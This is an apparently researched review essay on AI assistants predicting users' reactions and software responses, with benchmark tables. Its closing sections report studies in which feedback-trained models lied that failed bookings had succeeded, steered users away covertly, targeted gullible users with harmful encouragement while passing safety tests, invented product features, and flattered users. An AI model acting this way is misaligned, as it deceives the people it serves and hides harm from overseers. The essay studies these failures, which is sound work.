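Here S is the set of drafts, *u* is the simulated user's reply to draft *d*, and |u| is the length of that reply in tokens. The term π(u | h, d) is the probability the assistant gives to that exact reply, where *h* includes the conversation and any earlier drafts and predictions in the round. If a reply has two tokens and the assistant gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss for that reply is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04. If training raises both probabilities to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22.

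The assistant also learns by reinforcement. It holds four conversations about each task, and training makes the choices in the conversations that scored above the average of the four more likely. The score is the quality of the final result minus a small penalty for the user's time. The researchers limit the influence of the prediction loss so that it can't outweigh the reinforcement learning.

The next table gives the percentage of mathematics problems solved, the percentage of tests that the assistant's programs passed, and the overlap between its documents and reference articles on a scale of 0 to 100.

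| Assistant | Mathematics | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary prompt | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| Reinforcement only, ordinary prompt | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| Full method | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |
| Full method without the prediction loss | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| Full method without the time penalty | 82.2 | 54.4 | 19.2 |
| Full method without either | 77.2 | 48.1 | 18.1 |

The main result is a gain in mathematics from 74.1% to 79.6%, but the prediction loss accounts for only a third of it. An assistant that planned, drafted, predicted and revised without that loss reached 77.8%. The remaining 1.8 points are about equal to the standard error on each score.

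The evidence for the prediction loss is stronger across all the tasks together. The loss raised scores in mathematics, coding and writing, both with and without the time penalty. In mathematics without the penalty, the gain was five points. It also reduced the number of replies users had to write by 8% in coding and 17% in writing. Each version had only one training run, so some of these differences may come from random variation in training.

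The predictions themselves improved. In coding, the word overlap between predicted and actual replies, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 14.0 to 43.8 with the prediction loss but ended at 12.8 without it. In mathematics it rose only from 11.9 to 19.7 with the loss. Part of the gain in coding may have come from the simulated user being told to answer "ok" whenever a program looked right. But in all three subjects, GPT-4o mini, which compared meaning instead of words, also rated the predictions well above those of the version trained without the loss.

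More accurate predictions may make the revisions better, but the evidence is indirect. In mathematics, hidden revisions improved the answer more in the version trained with the prediction loss. In coding, when the first program failed a test, that version's average score eventually recovered to 46.2, against 40.5 for the version without the loss. The version with the loss both predicts and revises better, but the loss may have improved the two skills separately. A more direct test would replace the predicted reply with one from another conversation and check whether the revision got worse. *BASIS* ran a similar test by supplying beliefs from the wrong user.

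The mathematics task also does little to test whether the assistant can model another mind. Its simulated user has the correct answer, objects when the assistant gets it wrong and expresses satisfaction when the assistant gets it right. Predicting an objection is therefore almost the same as suspecting a mistake in one's own working, a useful skill that an assistant could learn from an answer key. The coding and writing tasks are better tests of theory of mind because the user has requirements that the assistant must discover.

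Predicting such requirements can be a bad substitute for asking about them. If the assistant doesn't know whether a user has a second copy of a report, imagining the user's answer won't tell it. The researchers make this point too, but after training the assistant almost never asked anything in mathematics or coding. When they altered the training to keep questions common, scores fell in all three subjects, by seven points in mathematics and by 0.3 in writing. Pushing o1-preview to ask questions improved its performance in MindGames, probably because a persuader there has much more to find out than someone solving a mathematics problem, which is complete as stated.

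### Rewarding the conversation that follows

An assistant can learn to choose good replies without predicting any. *CollabLLM* (2025) takes a reply that the assistant might give, has a simulated user and the assistant continue the conversation from there, and scores the whole conversation against the user's goal *g*. The reward for reply *a* is the average over many such continuations *f*:

reward(a) = average over *f* of R(h, a, f | g)

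Training then favours replies that tend to lead to good conversations. A clarifying question may irritate a user at first and still earn a high reward, because it saves two rounds of corrections later. The revision loop in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* looks only one message ahead. It could discard a draft because it expects the user to ask a question about it, even if that question would have led somewhere useful. (Its reinforcement training does score whole conversations, which should offset some of this.)

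An assistant trained with CollabLLM's method may not be able to state how the user will react, so it may have functional Theory of Mind without the literal kind. Explicit predictions have the practical advantage that a developer can log them, compare them with what the user actually said and find out where the assistant misjudges people. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* didn't test CollabLLM, so there is no direct evidence on which approach produces the better assistant.

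### When the user is another model

Both methods learn from simulated users, which in most research are assistant models instructed to act like a person. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) shows how poorly these models can imitate real users. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked for the answer. A person who wanted to know the answer would be unable to give it, but GPT-4o, playing the user, gave an answer 61% of the time. The smaller GPT-4o mini did so only 20% of the time. GPT-4o also hardly ever ended a conversation at the point where the real user had.

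Naous and colleagues built an alternative called UserLM-8b. They trained it on about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations to write the users' messages instead of the assistant's. It receives a one-line summary of the user's goal, and it can end the conversation. On the multiple-choice test, it avoided answering its own question 94% of the time.

UserLM-8b is also better than the assistant version of Llama-3-8B at predicting what real people write. On conversations from a different collection, and without the summary of the user's aim, UserLM-8b gave the tokens of the real messages a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 15, compared with about 1 in 40 for Llama-3-8B. With the summary, UserLM-8b improved to about 1 in 7, but an agent would not have that summary, because GPT-4o wrote it after reading the entire conversation.

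An assistant's measured performance depends on which model simulates the user. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of mathematics and coding tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic. That figure may be too low, because UserLM-8b passed on about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and often added demands, such as forbidding certain programming functions. Real users also leave out information and add demands, but the researchers didn't have people attempt these tasks, so we don't know how often.

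In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested with real people whether the choice of simulated user in training affects how good the assistant becomes. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, against different simulated users and kept everything else the same. Then 283 people worked on a writing task with two of the assistants side by side, choosing the better answer at each turn. The assistant trained with a model role-playing the user won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained original, about what chance would produce. The assistant trained with a simulator built from real users' messages, in much the same way as UserLM-8b, won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the assistant trained with the role-playing model.

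Scores from tests with simulated users did not show this difference. The next table shows the AI judges' average rating, out of 100, for each assistant's conversations.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-play | Trained with the simulator built from real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Simulator built from real messages | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
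| A second such simulator, new to every assistant | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

Testing only with the role-playing model would have suggested that both kinds of training worked equally well. The assistant trained through role-play had partly learned to get good reactions from one simulated user.

On a benchmark of real users' requests, moving from a 14-billion-parameter role-player to a 32-billion-parameter one made no significant difference to the assistants it trained. But when the simulator built from real messages was enlarged from 7 to 32 billion parameters, its assistant's win rate against the original rose from 67.9% to 75.0%. Suh and colleagues' results suggest that better assistants are no better as simulators, which is a milder claim than Naous and colleagues' view that they are worse.

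Simulated users differ from people in fairly consistent ways. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people, using the same agent and the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators behaved more alike than the people did. They gave more information at the start and pushed back less often when things went wrong, and many of them rated the agent more generously.

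This biases an assistant's learned predictions of user reactions in a known direction. If its training partner rarely objects, the assistant will underestimate how often real users object, and it will send drafts it should have revised. In the folder example, it would be too confident that the user will approve the deletion and would underestimate the chance of an angry message afterwards.

*Collaborative Theory of Mind* is vulnerable to this problem because it used the same role-playing model to train and test the assistant. It names a study with human users as the most important next step. Suh and colleagues found that the choice of simulator made no significant difference to their assistants in coding and mathematics, which gives some reason for optimism about the paper's scores in those subjects. But people who ask for help with a mathematics problem don't usually have the answer key,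 so a real user might thank the assistant for a wrong answer. If the assistant correctly predicted this reaction, the prediction would give it no reason to revise the answer.

Simulators like UserLM-8b could also predict how a user will react to a reply. An agent could give the simulator the conversation and each candidate reply, sample twenty reactions to each reply, and count the objections. Neither Naous and colleagues nor Suh and colleagues tried this. A developer who did would have to check the counts against real users' reactions, because a simulator that writes like people in general may still be wrong about a particular user.

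### How a robot's movement looks to people

The same question arises when the action is a robot's movement. A movement is legible if an observer can tell from it what the robot is trying to do. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, used language models in place of the observer. In one scene, a robot called Fetch picks up a block and steps to its left, showing which of two locations it is heading for. The model has to predict whether a human observer would find this legible.

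The models did well on plain scenes like this one, so Verma and colleagues altered the scenes. In one version, Fetch has a label on its head that reads "Not a Legible robot", which should make no difference because the print is too small for the observer to read. In another, the observer's view is blurred, so they can't judge the movement at all. The models' answers did not stay accurate under changes of this kind, and the researchers concluded that the earlier success had given an illusion of Theory of Mind.

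If the tiny label changes a model's answer, the model is treating the label as something the observer knows, as GPT-4o did with the snake in the toolbox. The study dates from January 2024, so its results don't show how current models behave, but its altered scenes would still be a good test for them. A robot, unlike a chatbot, can often use its own position and the observer's to work out what that person can see. It can then help prevent this error by giving the language model only those facts.

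## Predicting how software and other surroundings will respond

Software often responds to an agent's action before any person does. To predict that response, an agent needs a world model, which gives P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state *s′* given the present state *s* and the action *a*. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys world models that work in text, writing out the web page, program output or reply that would result from an action. The survey distinguishes digital worlds, governed by computer systems, from social worlds, governed by human behaviour, though a single action can affect both.

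### One refund form

Suppose a courier leaves a parcel at the wrong address and records it as delivered. The customer's agent fills in a refund form on the shop's website. What happens next depends on how the shop handles claims:

- **Fixed rules.** The database pays every claim that has a real order number, arrives within 30 days and has attachments below the size limit. The agent only needs to know these rules.
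- **People.** A clerk reads every claim. The outcome depends on what the clerk believes, and the courier's record says that the parcel arrived.
- **A mixture.** The database checks the form and pays claims under £50, but sends larger ones to the clerk.

For an £80 claim at the third shop, the forecast has two parts:

P(refund) = P(form accepted) · Σₘ P(m) · P(refund | m)

Suppose an agent submits a refund claim for a misdelivered parcel through a website, and a clerk reviews it. The website accepts the form with probability 0.98, and there is a 0.8 probability that the clerk believes the parcel was delivered correctly. If she pays 10% of claims she disbelieves and 90% of the others, the chance of a refund is 0.98 × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 0.25. Only the sum in parentheses, which gives the chance that the clerk pays, requires a model of a mind. Attaching a photograph of the parcel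 on the wrong doorstep might lower the probability that she believes in the delivery to 0.1, but the file might be too large, reducing the chance that the website accepts the form to 0.9. The chance of a refund would then rise to 0.9 × (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), or about 0.74.

*Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes physical from mental world models by what each includes in the state. A physical world model tracks properties such as position and material, and looking at something changes none of them. A mental world model also tracks beliefs, intentions and emotions. When the clerk opens the photograph, the shop's database may not change, so only a model that includes her beliefs can explain why her decision changes.

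### Fixed rules can still surprise an agent

Software can be hard to predict even though it has no beliefs to infer. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment, incidents and expenses. The test contains more than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows, which agents can't see.

In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to a user whose security clearance is just high enough for both. The first assignment gives the user more than three items, so a workflow lowers the user's clearance by one level. The lower clearance triggers another workflow, which removes any equipment that now requires a higher clearance than the user has. The agent sees only confirmations that its assignments succeeded.

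When Gupta and colleagues showed agents a log of every change in the database, the success rate rose by as much as seven times. The log records changes only after they happen, so this result shows how much worse agents do when they can't see the effects of their actions, but not that they can predict those effects.

In *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026) directly tested how well models foresee the effects of an action. Models had to list every database field that the action would change, along with its new value. The score is the number of correctly predicted changes divided by the number of distinct changes that were predicted or occurred. If a model predicts four changes, four occur and two match, it scores 2/6, or 33%.

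| Model | Without the rules | With the rules | With the rules, ignoring the new values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 10.9% | 40.5% | 59.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 10.3% | 38.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 9.8% | 41.8% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 10.4% | 41.4% | 59.5% |

Including the rules in the prompt roughly quadrupled the scores, but the models' lists still overlapped with what actually happened by only about 40%. Training on recorded changes raised the score of Qwen-3.5-27B, a smaller model, from 40.4% to 50.9% when it had the rules, but only from 9.8% to 10.6% when it didn't. The simulated companies in the test were absent from the training data, so the training seems to have taught the model to apply rules rather than to guess them.

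Nair and colleagues therefore recommend that an agent look up the relevant rules in the live system before predicting. This also protects the agent from errors when an administrator changes a rule, which would make a model trained on old records wrong. Some outcomes will still be uncertain because they depend on the order in which the platform runs its rules. Even so, the agent has an advantage that it lacks when predicting the clerk, whose beliefs aren't written down anywhere.

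### Training an agent to predict what comes next

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, which first appeared in February 2026, trains an agent to predict the next response, whether it comes from a tool or a user. The same model later chooses the actions, so this is practice for the agent and not a separate simulator. The training works as follows:

1. The agent attempts some tasks, and the researchers record the history, the action and the response at each step.
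2. A helper model, trained on a tenth of these records, tries to predict the rest. The researchers discard most of the responses that it finds easy.
3. The agent reads a history and an action, reasons about them and writes the response it expects.
4. A program compares this prediction with the real response and gives a reward.
5. The agent makes several predictions for each case, and training makes those that scored above the group's average more likely.

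For ordinary text, the comparison uses an embedding model, which turns a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between a prediction ŝ and the real response *s* is

d(ŝ, s) = 1 − cos(E(ŝ), E(s))

where E gives the list of numbers and cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. The reward is 1 if the distance is below a threshold and 0 otherwise. This works badly for structured data from tools, because a missing field barely changes the embedding. For those responses, the researchers scored the overlap in wording instead.

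They tested the method with Qwen2.5-7B (2024) on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and with Qwen3-8B (2025) on τ²-Bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated user.

| Training | ALFWorld tasks completed | τ²-Bench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Same data, with a reward only for correct formatting | 15.1% | 32.2% |
| Reproducing the next response word for word | 2.8% | 27.9% |
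| Reinforcement World Model Learning | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Reward for completing tasks | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Reinforcement World Model Learning, then reward for completing tasks | 87.9% | 43.7% |

The formatting control shows that exposure to the data explains little of the improvement. Prediction training alone worked about as well as rewarding completed tasks on τ²-Bench, but far less well on ALFWorld. Part of the benefit seems to be basic knowledge of the tools. On τ²-Bench, the share of invalid tool calls, such as those with made-up names, fell from 24.9% to 8.8%.

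The researchers also tried having a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, judge the predictions. When the judge could award partial credit, the trained agent completed only 3.6% of the ALFWorld tasks, fewer than before training. In one case, the agent was about to walk to a countertop and predicted that the next observation would describe what was on it. That would be true whatever was there. The judge gave the prediction full marks even though its instructions required all the important information to be present. Training against such a judge rewards vague predictions. Restricting the judge to scores of 0 or 1 helped on ALFWorld, but the agent still completed less than half as many tasks as it did with the embedding score.

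Embeddings are also an imperfect measure of whether a prediction is correct. A reward based partly on them counted 76% of the trained agent's predictions as correct on ALFWorld and 74% on τ²-Bench. Human raters, who didn't know which model had written each prediction, accepted 67% and 61%. The improvement is still real, since they had accepted only 11% and 13% before training.

The τ²-Bench training provides less evidence about predicting people, because about 60% of the responses used came from tools and the users behind the rest were language models. For structured tool data, the agent had to predict only which fields would appear, such as an account balance, and not the values in them.

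### Simulating an action before taking it

An agent can also consult a world model when choosing an action. In 2024, systems called WebDreamer and WMA did this on websites. The agent proposed several actions, a language model described what each would lead to, and the agent took the action with the best simulated result. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) adds a way to reject all the proposed actions. If a judge assigns low confidence to every simulated result, the agent receives the judge's reasons and proposes new actions before acting on the website.

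*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested how far ahead such simulations stay accurate. Three models, the newest of them Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), picked the real next state from two candidates 77% to 86% of the time. But when they wrote a plan for a whole task, only 50% to 65% of the plans matched the correct procedure. The tasks differ in format as well as length, and choosing between two options is easier than writing a plan. With a relevant tutorial, the models got 85% to 95% of the plans right, which suggests that they had mostly lacked knowledge of the particular website or program.

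They then varied the simulation from one to four steps ahead. WebDreamer's success rate levelled off and declined beyond two steps, while a version that consulted tutorials improved up to three. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 28.5% of desktop-computer tasks without simulation, 31.2% with WebDreamer and 38.5% with simulation and tutorials. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, on a different set of tasks, with tutorials made from recorded attempts. It completed 45.8% without simulation, 46.4% with WebDreamer and 49.3% with simulation and tutorials, so simulation without tutorials made almost no difference.

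Even a perfect simulator may not help agents choose better actions. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents try any action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it for real, across four games and robot tasks. Of nine models, six did worse on average with this option, one did the same, and only GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini improved, by one and two percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in almost every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Agents often got stuck in loops or kept planning without making progress. Requiring them to simulate before acting lowered average success on all four tasks.

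The experiment may understate the value of simulation. In Qian and colleagues' procedure, each simulated action uses up one of the agent's limited turns, so an agent that simulates a lot has fewer real moves left. They also found that agents that simulated more often had lower success rates, but hard tasks could cause both. Still, the results show that an accurate forecast is not enough if an agent requests it at the wrong time or uses it badly. The language models that predicted an opponent would play rock but didn't play paper had a similar problem.

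*From Word to World* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) reports better results from simulating only purchases in an imitation online shop, where buying a product ends the task and can't be undone. Before each purchase, a world model predicted whether the product would satisfy the request. If it predicted that the product wouldn't, the agent kept shopping.

| Agent | No check | Up to 2 checks | Up to 4 checks | Up to 50 checks |
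|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 62.0% |

All seven agents in the study did better with checks, though the strongest gained at most four points. This is evidence that simulation can prevent a mistake an agent can't undo, but the mistake here is only buying the wrong product in a mock shop.

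Harmful side effects are harder to catch because they may not appear in the next state. *SafePred* (2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes old log files. The computer works normally afterwards, but auditors can't later trace what happened. The system uses a world model to predict short-term and long-term risks, checks them against a safety policy and steers the agent away from dangerous actions. This can take a lot of computation if a large language model has to make the predictions for every action. *DreamGuard* (2026) instead uses a small neural network that updates its estimate of risk as the agent works.

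Nobody appears to have published results on these tests for the leading models of December 2026. The newest models covered here, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, have scores only on the database tests.

### How errors add up

A world model that looks several steps ahead builds each prediction on the previous one. If it predicts each step correctly with probability 0.95 and the errors are independent, the chance that ten steps are all correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. At 0.99 per step the chance is 0.90, and at 0.80 it is 0.11. After the first mistake, the model is predicting from an incorrect situation, so later predictions may drift further from reality. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists short simulations among the remedies.

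This arithmetic can be too pessimistic, because a prediction may be wrong in ways that don't affect the plan. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B as a world model, had seven agents attempt tasks inside it, and then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. The last column below gives the success rate of these replays divided by the agents' success rate when they worked in the real environment from the start.

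| Environment | Next state exactly right: Claude Sonnet 4.5, given three examples | Next state exactly right: trained Qwen2.5-7B | Success of replayed actions, relative to working directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 96% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 91% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 92% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 56.7% | 79.1% | 67% |

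At 70.6% accuracy per step, the world model would get ten TextWorld predictions in a row exactly right about 3% of the time, yet the replayed actions succeeded almost as often as usual. Many of the predictions counted as errors probably described the same state in different words. In WebShop, the world model scored higher per step but did much worse over whole tasks, because it couldn't reproduce the shop's varied search results, and an invented product can ruin a shopping plan. Starting the simulation from real search results raised the whole-task figure for GPT-4o from 56% to nearly 100%.

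An agent can get the same benefit by acting one step at a time and checking each result. Each forecast then starts from the real state, so earlier mistakes don't accumulate. In a ten-step task that ends with deleting a folder, an agent that simulates everything in advance has a 60% chance of getting every step right. If it carries out the nine reversible steps and checks each result, it has to forecast only the deletion, with a 95% chance of being right. Observation can't remove the remaining 5% risk, because the agent would discover a wrong forecast only after deleting the folder.

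Looking at the result also fails when it is hidden or comes late. The agent that assigned the equipment checked the response, but the response didn't include the user's clearance. The refund website will report an oversized photograph at once, and the agent can shrink it and try again. But the clerk may not read the claim for several days, and if she decides it is dishonest, a corrected form may not change her mind. The agent can learn the website's rules by trial and error, but it needs to predict the clerk's reaction before it submits the claim.

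## The difference between a user's reaction and a user's good

An agent can predict someone's reaction correctly and still serve them badly. In the folder example, the agent gives a probability of 0.86 that the user will approve the deletion, and almost all of that probability comes from the case where the user wrongly believes a backup exists.

The agent could forecast the user's immediate reaction, their informed reaction or their welfare. The user would probably say yes now, but if they knew that the folder held the only copy of the report, they would probably say no, since the chance of approval falls to 0.05. Their welfare is how things turn out for them, and it can differ from their informed reaction because informed people also make mistakes. The user might read the warning, decide that nobody will need the report again and approve anyway, and the tax office might then ask for it a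 month later.

Reactions are by far the easiest of these to observe because they arrive within seconds. The informed reaction comes only after someone tells the user about the missing backup. Effects on welfare may take months to appear, and the developer may never hear about them. Developers therefore have a lot of data on users' reactions and very little on their welfare.

### How better prediction could do harm

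Both agents in the original example, one aware of the user's mistake and one not, were trying to keep the report safe. Now suppose a developer scores them on whether the user approves.

| Scored on | Agent that knows the user is mistaken | Agent that assumes the user knows |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the report | Warns | Doesn't warn |
| Winning approval | Doesn't warn (expects approval with probability 0.86, or 0.05 with a warning) | Has no reason to prefer either (expects 0.05 both ways) |

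When the score depends on the report, the agent that understands the user does better. When it depends on approval, the same understanding gives the agent a reason to keep quiet. The general argument has three premises:

1. Training rewards an assistant for users' approval.
2. An assistant can win approval by creating a false belief or leaving one in place.
3. An assistant with a better model of the user will find more chances to do this.

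If all three are true, improving an assistant's Theory of Mind without changing its reward will make it worse for its users.

### Do developers reward approval?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Street suspected in 2024 that this training was encouraging sycophancy, which is agreement that pleases the user at the cost of accuracy. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to a report from The Verge, *Openai chatgpt gpt 4o update sycophantic*. Its training signals included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

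When people compare answers to produce training data, they show only a weak preference for agreement with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far each answer in three collections of human ratings agreed with the user. In one collection, from Anthropic, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In another, with raters from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. When raters favoured agreement, the user was often right. The most important exception was in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. Voters there favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim.

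The researchers didn't train a model on these ratings, so they couldn't show how much sycophancy a weak preference produces. They did train one on ratings from an AI judge, a common substitute for human raters. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, and had Claude Opus write a marking guide for each. The instructions to Claude never mentioned sycophancy, but the guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of training, copies of the small model Llama 3.2 3B agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for copies trained on guides that favoured the opposite values. This 3-point gap is small, but it was only 0.3 points at step 10 and was still growing.

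*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found in two experiments with 1,604 people that participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than candid ones and trusted the model more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 398 people discussed policy or revised emails with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Under pressure from a simulated user, the version instructed to put accuracy first answered 81.9% of factual questions correctly, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly above the ordinary one.

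Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people thought a chatbot with added sycophancy was less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. They also sent the same opening messages to 102 models and found no increase in sycophancy over time.

These findings are consistent if approval rises with agreement up to roughly the level of agreement ordinary chatbots show, then levels off or falls. Rewarding average approval would then keep sycophancy at about its current level, which is already a problem, rather than steadily increase it.

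### Approval won through a false belief

The evidence for the second premise is stronger. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations covered therapy-style support, travel bookings, advice about risky behaviour, and politics.

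In the booking conversations, the model's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip so that the user would drop the idea. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model steered users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

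Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, traced the problem to the moment at which people give feedback. Someone who rates a conversation as soon as it ends has to guess what will follow from it, and the assistant can influence the guess. In simplified form, they are rating the foresight value

Σₛ b(s) · U(s)

where *s* runs over the possible states of the world, b(s) is the probability that the rater gives to each state after the conversation, and U(s) is how well the user can expect to do in that state. An assistant can raise this sum without helping anyone, by shifting b(s) towards pleasant states. A user who is sure of a backup expects to lose nothing by deleting the folder, so the foresight value is 0, although the real loss is 100.

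The proposed remedy, hindsight simulation, replaces the rater's beliefs with a simulation:

1. The assistant advises a user, who then makes a decision.
2. A world model that hasn't seen the conversation generates the consequences.
3. The rater sees those consequences and only then gives feedback.

The rating now depends on

Σₛ P(s) · U(s)

where P(s) comes from the world model. The simulation may contain errors, but the assistant can't cause them by what it tells the user, so it gains nothing from misleading anyone about the outcome.

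Liang and colleagues tested this with a shopping assistant that could see the price and eight features of three products, which customers could learn only by asking. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and raters and simulated the consequences. With immediate feedback, one assistant learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with Llama-3-8B assistants trained on either immediate feedback or feedback given after the simulated consequences.

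| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once buyers knew whether the product met their needs | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 for a product that lacks the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

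The two assistants differ greatly in both the informed reaction and the result for the shopper, which a developer who looked only at the first row would miss. Shopping is a favourable test, though, because each customer had a clear requirement that a product either met or didn't. A simulation also protects users only from consequences that the world model can predict. If the model doesn't predict the letter from the tax office, it will rate deleting the report as harmless. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of events will need more elaborate simulations.

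### Picking out the user to mislead

An assistant that can tell users apart can give each one the level of agreement that pleases them. In another experiment, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated therapy users reward harmful encouragement. These users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour, including drug use, while giving everyone else proper advice.

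This model scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language as it had before training. Using safety examples for up to 75% of the training data did little to stop the harm but improved the test scores, which made the model look safer than it was.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to single out a small group without being told to. It can't show how many such people exist, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. They also didn't compare models that were better and worse at understanding users, which a direct test of the third premise would require. No such experiment appears to have been published.

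Studies that vary how much a model knows about the user come closest to testing whether it adjusts its answers to the reactions it predicts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages, each attributed to a specific invented person and containing a claim that called for some caution. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that person just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, while a profile of someone else made little difference. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement, but only 14% of those whose writers welcomed it. This is what you would expect if the models were adjusting their answers in this way.

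Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real histories from 38 students who had chatted with an assistant for two weeks. They then had models explain political topics with and without each student's history, and the students rated how far the explanations reflected their own views. Histories increased this mirroring only where the model could infer the student's politics correctly, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Mirroring of this kind therefore depended on an accurate reading of the person, as the third premise requires. (An explanation that reflects someone's politics isn't necessarily inaccurate.)

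But accurate knowledge of a user doesn't have to lead to flattery. In the Meta team's test, the right profile raised GPT-4o mini's rate of inappropriate agreement by 21.4 points and Claude 4.6 Opus's by only 0.3. Jain and colleagues found that summaries of users' histories increased Gemini 2.5 Pro's overly agreeable advice by 45%, with no significant change in GPT 5.1. The less affected models had probably been trained in a way that made them less inclined to use what they knew to please users, rather than being worse at understanding people. The third premise therefore looks plausible for an assistant that seeks approval, but not for all assistants. These studies only cover models up to the first half of 2026, so they don't show how the leading models of December 2026 behave.

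### Worse than what?

Even a sycophantic assistant may be better than none. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people decisions from 30 tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or decided alone. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and on tasks with a right answer it improved accuracy by 0.12. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would move people further apart.

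Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, so the useful information still gets through. A chatbot that was more sycophantic than users were used to did less to bring them together, but it didn't leave them further apart than having no chatbot.

Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a candid one. In one experiment, people read about a quarrel and imagined themselves as the person whom online readers had judged to be in the wrong. Those who saw a sycophantic reply considered themselves 62% more in the right and were 28% less willing to repair the relationship than those who saw a candid one. When other participants discussed a real conflict of their own, the differences were 25% and 10%. Nobody had established who was at fault in those conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

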